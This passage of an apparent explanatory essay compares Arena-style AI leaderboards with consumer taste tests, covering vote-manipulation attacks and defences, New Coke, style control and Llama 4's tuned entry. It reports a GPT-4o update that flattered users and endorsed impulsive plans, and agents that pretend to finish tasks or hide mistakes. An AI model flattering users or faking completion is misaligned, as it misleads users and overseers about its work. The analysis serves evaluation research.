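This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful attack would look like ordinary voting and the public data don't identify voters, so outsiders can't check. The simulations show only that hiding the models' names is not enough protection. They don't show that an attack would succeed, because the vote counts in the table assume that the attacker got past the bot detection, rate limits and checks for malicious users that Arena already had.

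### What each defence costs an attacker

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* measures a defence by how much it adds to the price of an attack:

total cost = accounts × price per account + conversations × cost per conversation + preparation

With no defences, an attacker needs only one account and conversations are almost free, so the attacker pays only for preparation, which the researchers estimate at $440. If each account allowed 100 conversations, moving a model from fifth to first would take 2,060 accounts. If the site also ignored votes on repeated prompts, each conversation would cost about $2.20 to prepare, or roughly $450,000 in total. Ignoring votes on repeated prompts would work less well against a company promoting its own model, because the company has other ways to recognise its model's answers.

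| Defence | What it does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Makes each account expensive | Some honest users may leave or vote differently |
| Limits per voter | Forces an attacker to use many accounts | Restricts the most active honest voters |
| Random pairing | Makes the target model appear rarely | Stops less of an attack that uses every battle |
| Tests for unusual voting | Remove the votes of crude attackers | Can miss careful attackers and remove honest people with unusual tastes |
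| Delayed publication | Hides an attack's immediate effect and gives the organiser time to check | Readers wait longer for scores |
| Open data | Lets outsiders look for suspicious patterns | Gives attackers the same information |

Verified identity and limits per voter work best together. Without verification, people can get around a limit by opening more accounts, and a verified voter can still cast thousands of votes if there is no limit. Limits also reduce the influence of a few very active honest voters, so they would improve the ranking even if nobody cheated.

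Tests for unusual voting had mixed results. Min and colleagues simulated suspending users who made the same choice many times in a row. This removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack but would not stop more varied attacks. They also tried discarding upsets, meaning votes for a model that was a clear underdog based on past results. At the strictest setting, this reduced their attacker's gain from about ten places to six or seven.

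Discarding upsets would also damage an honest ranking. A model rated 200 points below its opponent should win 24% of their battles. The strictest filter would delete all those wins, so the stronger model would appear unbeatable. The filter would also make it harder for an improved model to overcome a low early rating. Judging voters by their whole record, as Zhao and colleagues suggested for careless voting, would do less damage.

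### Named players, anonymous voters and recruited tasters

Chess federations know who played every game, so they can act after the event by correcting a rating, refusing an invitation or banning a player. The risk of this deters others. Because a punishment harms a named person, it requires strong evidence about that person, which a general pattern like the one in sumo doesn't provide.

A site with anonymous voters can do little more than discard votes and block accounts, and a blocked voter can return with a new account. But wrongly ignoring someone's votes does that person almost no harm, so Arena can act on weaker evidence than a chess federation can, provided that its filters don't systematically exclude people with particular tastes. Arena could in principle also punish the company whose model benefits from suspicious votes, but that would be fair only with evidence that the company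 was responsible. Otherwise, a rival could cast such votes to get the model removed.

Dishonest voting is a small problem for a tasting laboratory that recruits its judges. The laboratory decides who takes part, excludes people with a stake in the product and controls how often each person votes. If 100 consumers each compare two sauces once, one dishonest person casts only 1% of the votes. A cheat who wanted more influence would have to get accomplices onto the panel.

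Arena could rely on recruited judges too, but it would lose the range of real requests that its visitors bring. It could instead use a small recruited panel as a check. If a model did much better with open voters than with the panel on the same prompts, Arena would have a reason to examine the votes for that model. The gap alone would not justify a penalty, because different tastes could also explain it.

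### How much to publish

An attacker can learn from public ratings how ordinary users tend to vote, which makes dishonest votes easier to disguise. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* therefore tests adding random noise to the published scores. More noise exposed more of the simulated attackers, but it also put more models in the wrong order. The leading models on Text Arena have such similar scores that even a little noise would change their order.

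Withholding the individual votes would do less harm to readers, but it might not protect the ranking much. In the main test by Min and colleagues, an attacker with the full voting record and one who knew only the published scores each raised their model about ten places. In a smaller, more realistic simulation with 25 models, the attacker with the full record gained five places on average and the other gained three. Withholding the votes would also prevent outside researchers from checking the ranking at all.

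A reasonable compromise would be for Arena to publish the votes several months late, with a random code for each voter. Researchers could then look for the kind of pattern that exposed match-fixing in sumo, such as accounts that first appeared around a model's launch, favoured it far more than regular voters did, and then stopped voting. A launch also attracts genuine fans, so researchers would have to rule out that explanation, as Duggan and Levitt ruled out extra effort in sumo. Arena could leave out the prompts, since linking all of one person's prompts could reveal who they are, and the test needs only the models, votes, dates and codes.

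## Checking whether entries are tuned to please the judge

A ranking can reward the wrong qualities even when every vote is honest. Voters choose the answer they prefer after a short look, and a company that trains its model on such choices will strengthen whatever wins votes. That includes accuracy and clarity, but may also include length, neat formatting and agreement with the user. Collecting more votes measures these preferences more precisely, but doesn't show whether voters would still prefer the same answer after running its code or acting on its advice.

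Food companies face the same problem with products that do well in a tasting booth. The best-known case is New Coke, the sweeter recipe that replaced the original Coca-Cola in the United States in April 1985. The company brought the original back after 79 days. Parts of the usual story are doubtful, though writers often use it to argue that blind taste tests mislead.

### How Coca-Cola tested New Coke

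From 1981 to 1984, Coca-Cola tested the new taste on more than 190,000 people in 25 American and Canadian cities, according to Time's *Fiddling with the Real Thing*. The new taste won 55% to 45% in blind tests and 61% to 39% when tasters knew which drink was which. The Los Angeles Times' *Coca-Cola Will Soon Taste Sweeter, Report Says* gave a separate figure for regular Coke drinkers, from a secret company survey that a trade newsletter had obtained.

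| Tasters | Share preferring the new taste | Equivalent rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, blind | 55% | 35 points |
| Regular Coke drinkers | 53% | 21 points |
| Everyone, after learning which drink was which | 61% | 78 points |

With 190,000 tasters, the margin of error on the 55% would be about 0.2 percentage points, so the sample was large enough. But Coca-Cola was using a choice between two drinks to decide whether to withdraw one of them. Ira Herbert, its head of marketing, admitted to Time in July 1985 that the company had not made clear enough to tasters that choosing the new drink would mean losing the old one. The fact-checking site Snopes blames secrecy, since asking people about a replacement would have revealed the plan.

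According to a reference article from EBSCO, Coca-Cola did ask how people would feel about losing the old drink, though popular accounts often say it never did. The article reports that about 12% of those who favoured Coke said they would be distressed if it were unavailable. Some people at headquarters expected half of this group to accept the change, and executives thought that former Pepsi drinkers would make up for the rest. If the article is right, the company had a warning and misjudged it.

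A paired comparison also records which drink a person prefers, but not how much they care. Among regular Coke drinkers, 47 out of 100 preferred the old taste, but the company withdrew it for everyone. By June its hotline was receiving 1,500 calls a day, up from 400 before the change, according to Coca-Cola's *New Coke*. The most prominent protester, a retired investor named Gay Mullins, had chosen New Coke over the original in two blind tests, Time reported. The tests may well have measured his taste correctly, but nobody could have predicted from them that he would campaign for the original.

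### A sip or a whole case

Another popular explanation is that tasters took only a sip. A sweeter drink is supposed to win on the first mouthful and become cloying by the end of the can. Coca-Cola had made this argument itself, answering Pepsi's advertised taste tests with the slogan "One sip is not enough".

Kohavi (2024), in *Big Launches are Hard to Predict*, objects that the company's researchers were not so naive. He summarises a book by the Atlanta reporter Thomas Oliver, which describes a home trial in 200 households of heavy soft-drink users. Each household received two cases of a trial drink in ordinary Coke bottles and was told it had been "processed differently". The response was overwhelmingly favourable.

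The trial shows that Coca-Cola did test at home, but it is weak evidence that people would have preferred New Coke there. The company's technicians did not announce the final recipe until September 1984, so the households apparently tried an earlier one, and many of the 190,000 tasters probably did too. Approving of a free drink is also different from choosing it over the original. Even if each household had made that choice, a trial with 200 households would usually have missed a preference of 55% to 45%, which takes about 780 to detect reliably. Nocera, in *The real Coke, the real story*, calls the book "short and sketchy" and suspects that it mostly reuses Oliver's newspaper reports.

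The timing of the protests is a better reason to doubt the sip explanation. On 4 May 1985, the Los Angeles Times article *Coke Fans in a Fizz Over New Formula* quoted a woman in Anaheim, California, who compared the change to tearing down the Statue of Liberty. New Coke was due to reach restaurants and shops in her county that weekend at the earliest, so she could hardly have grown tired of its sweetness. Some people who drank it called it dull and watery, so its taste also mattered, but neither her complaint nor theirs shows that a preference reversed between the first sip and the last.

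To test for such a reversal, researchers would have to ask the same people to choose after one sip and again after several weeks of drinking it at home. Of the tasting studies discussed earlier, the Missouri steak study comes closest to this test, and its 60 families hardly changed their ratings in 12 weeks. Results for steak may not apply to sweet drinks, so the sip explanation remains plausible but unproven.

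### When the label decides

Two years before New Coke, the psychologists Woolfolk, Castellan and Brooks tested how much labels affect a cola comparison. Psychological Review's *The taste test and confounding variables* quotes their summary of one experiment, in which 60 people tasted the same cola from cups marked L and S. The tasters overwhelmingly said S was better. They may have liked the letter itself, since a lecturer quoted in the article found that more than 70% of psychology students preferred S to L.

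Kaswell (2011) describes another experiment, in which 30 people first said whether they preferred Coke or Pepsi. They then drank Coke from a Pepsi bottle and Pepsi from a Coke bottle. The label of their favourite brand influenced their choices significantly, while the difference in taste did not.

Kaswell also describes studies from 1962 and 1975 in which tasters identified Coke and Pepsi more often than chance, so at least some people can taste the difference. But the drinks are similar enough for a label to outweigh what people taste.

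A brand's influence can also change direction, as New Coke's did after the public quarrel changed what the name meant to tasters. Before the launch, knowing the names helped New Coke in the company's tests. Afterwards, according to Oliver's book as summarised by Kohavi, New Coke still beat Pepsi in blind tests but lost overwhelmingly when tasters knew the brands.

Random codes keep a brand name or a favoured letter from influencing tasters. Arena likewise hides the models' names, but it can't hide an answer's length, layout or tone. A company can therefore tune these features to win votes, and customers may not get the version that won the votes.

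### Llama 4 on Arena

Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. One of them, Maverick, entered Arena's ranking in second place with a score of 1,417. Meta's announcement described this entry as an experimental chat version optimised for conversation. Developers who downloaded Maverick received a different version, which ranked 32nd when LMArena added it to the leaderboard a few days later.

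LMArena published more than 2,000 of the entry's battles and said Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised for human preference. Many of the experimental version's answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. Voters preferred them without knowing which model had written them, so the votes fairly measured that version's appeal, but it was a mistake to treat its score as evidence about the downloadable model.

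The 30-place gap between the two versions can't be attributed to style alone. Meta may have changed more than the tone, and it had privately tested many variants, so the one it chose may have ranked high partly by chance. Arena now requires the released model to match the tested one, but a company can still release a model tuned to please voters.

### How style control works

A tasting laboratory can serve samples under red light so that their colour doesn't influence judgments of flavour. Arena can't conceal how long an answer is, so it estimates the effect of length and subtracts it. LMSYS introduced this adjustment, called style control, in August 2024. It adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula in the same way as the term for the advantage of playing at home:

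P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₃ + c₄x₄)/400))

Here d is the gap between the models' adjusted ratings. Each x measures how much more of one feature A's answer has than B's, and each c is the value of that feature in rating points. The four features are length, lists, headings and bold text. For length, the calculation starts with

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

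An answer twice as long as its rival therefore gets 1/3, whether the answers have 200 and 100 words or 2,000 and 1,000. Dividing by the standard deviation over all battles puts the four features on the same scale. The calculation then finds the ratings and the values of c that together best fit the votes.

LMSYS published its estimates as changes in log-odds. The table converts them to the change in rating points when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

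| Feature | All four features in the formula | Formatting only, without length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 43 points | – |
| Lists | 5 points | 19 points |
| Headings | 4 points | 8 points |
| Bold text | 3 points | 10 points |

Length mattered far more than formatting. Between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time. If a model's answers were typically half a standard deviation longer than its opponents', length would add about 22 points to its rating, which style control would remove. When LMSYS applied style control, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

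### What the adjustment can get wrong

Lists appear to be worth 19 points when the formula leaves out length, but only 5 when length is included. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the term for lists had absorbed part of the effect of length. The term for length could absorb other effects in the same way. Suppose one answer about a tax return covers an exemption that the other leaves out. The first answer will probably be longer, and voters may prefer it because of the exemption. Style control will then attribute some of that preference to length and take points from the more thorough model.

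Researchers could separate the two by borrowing the design of the L and S cups. They could write the same facts at two lengths, or with and without headings, and ask people to choose. Any preference would then come from the presentation. This would estimate the effect of style better than ordinary votes do, at least for answers that editors can shorten without losing anything.

Even a perfect estimate of the effect would not settle whether to subtract it. Headings improve an answer for someone looking for one step in a long set of instructions. But any company can easily add them, so they are weak evidence of how well a model reasons, which is a reason to subtract their effect. The unadjusted rating may be more useful to someone choosing a chatbot to use as it comes, while the adjusted one is better for a developer who will specify the length and layout of the answers anyway.

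Style control also can't adjust for anything it doesn't measure, such as flattery, jokes or a confident tone. At the launch of Llama 4, LMArena placed the experimental Maverick second overall and fifth with style control. If length and formatting had accounted for its whole advantage over the public version, which ranked 32nd, the adjustment should have brought it much closer to that rank. The rest of the advantage must have come from unmeasured style, the substance of the answers, or both.

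The right adjustment may also depend on the task. In August 2025 Arena found that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, and made the plain Bradley-Terry model the default for the search leaderboard while it studied the difference. A longer search answer may, for example, give more sources to check. The change was sensible because an adjustment estimated for one kind of task can add bias when applied to another.

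### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Three weeks after the release of Llama 4, OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model, and within three days it began withdrawing the update. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI said in early May that its standard evaluations had looked good before the launch, and that people seemed to like the update in trials with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the launch checks specifically tested for sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. It later called this the wrong decision.

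Training was probably part of the cause. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users may approve of an answer that agrees with them, so a model trained to earn approval can learn to agree too readily. OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

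The GPT-4o update is better evidence than New Coke that short-term approval can reward a harmful quality, because approval was used to train the model and was a reason for launching it. It doesn't show that the same people changed their minds with longer use. Some of them may have kept enjoying the flattery, in which case a survey after a month wouldn't have revealed the problem either. The expert testers noticed the problem because they were describing the model's behaviour, much as trained assessors describe a flavour without saying whether they like it.

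### Measuring behaviour as well as votes

A leaderboard can also track what happens after a user receives an answer. Arena's Agent Arena records file downloads, which are some evidence that the user found the file worth keeping, as well as signs of disapproval, retries and how well a model responds to correction. On 8 October 2026 Arena added the Alignment Index, which uses real working sessions to measure failures such as unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Votes can easily miss these failures, because a user who believes that a task is finished may vote for a model that only pretended to finish it.

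Arena had to redefine two of Agent Arena's measures within five months of its opening in June 2026. Steerability originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake immediately after the user corrected it. Suppose two models each give 1,000 replies:

| Model | Mistakes | Fixed after correction | Left unfixed | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| B | 10 | 8 | 2 | 80% |

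Model A gets the higher score even though model B is clearly more reliable. B's few mistakes may also be the hardest to fix, which would lower its score further. On 30 September, Arena began judging every reply it could assess, so that a model gets credit for being right the first time. Repeated corrections still count more than a single one.

The second measure, Bash Recovery, had the same flaw. Bash is a program that agents use to run typed commands on a computer. The score depended on how many turns a model took to recover after a command failed, so a model whose commands never failed got no credit. Any later success also counted as a recovery, even if it was unrelated to the failure. On 12 October Arena replaced the measure with Bash Reliability, which measures failures per command, and many models' scores shifted.

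Arena also changed how it detects a failed command. Its old rules sometimes counted a correct test or an empty search as a failure, and missed errors that other commands hid. An AI judge now assesses each command by its purpose and result. This should be more accurate, but the score now depends on the judge, which needs the same checks for repeatability and bias as any other judge.

Companies can tune a model to behavioural measures too. Putting a two-line answer in a file could raise the model's download count, and making its mistakes harder to notice could reduce the number of corrections. These measures are most useful when they can contradict the votes. If a model wins more battles after an update but users retry its work more often, the organiser has a reason to read the conversations.

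### Combining three kinds of test

Food companies rarely rely on a single test. ESN's *Guidelines for Consumer Testing*, from a European network of sensory laboratories, recommends asking 80 to 100 consumers from the target market to choose between two products. If the company's own product loses or the votes split evenly, a trained panel then describes how the two differ, without stating a preference. Home trials test the product under the conditions in which people will use it.

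An entry can also win a comparison without being good enough. ASTM treats liking and preference as separate measurements because consumers may find a product unacceptable even when they prefer it to another. It also warns that its guide to unbranded tests leaves out brand, packaging, price and emotional associations, which also affect a product's success. New Coke's blind tests had the same limits. On Arena, a model can win a battle with the less dangerous of two bad answers to a medical question, and its rating will rise just as if the answer were good.

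A model leaderboard could combine the tests in a similar way. Ordinary users would vote as they do now, and trained assessors would examine a sample of the same answers. The assessors would not say which answers they preferred, but would record false statements, missing steps, needless length and unjustified agreement with the user. If a new version gained 30 points from voters and the assessors found no more errors but twice as much flattery, the organiser would know that voters were rewarding the flattery.

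The equivalent of a home trial would take longer. Volunteers could use one model for their normal work for two weeks and another for the next two, with half starting on each model. They would then choose which to keep, knowing that they would lose the other, a choice that Coca-Cola failed to put clearly to its tasters. With 200 volunteers, the trial could reliably detect only a preference of about 60% to 40% or stronger, so it could not rank the leaders on Text Arena. But a company could use it to check a large lead before replacing one model with another.
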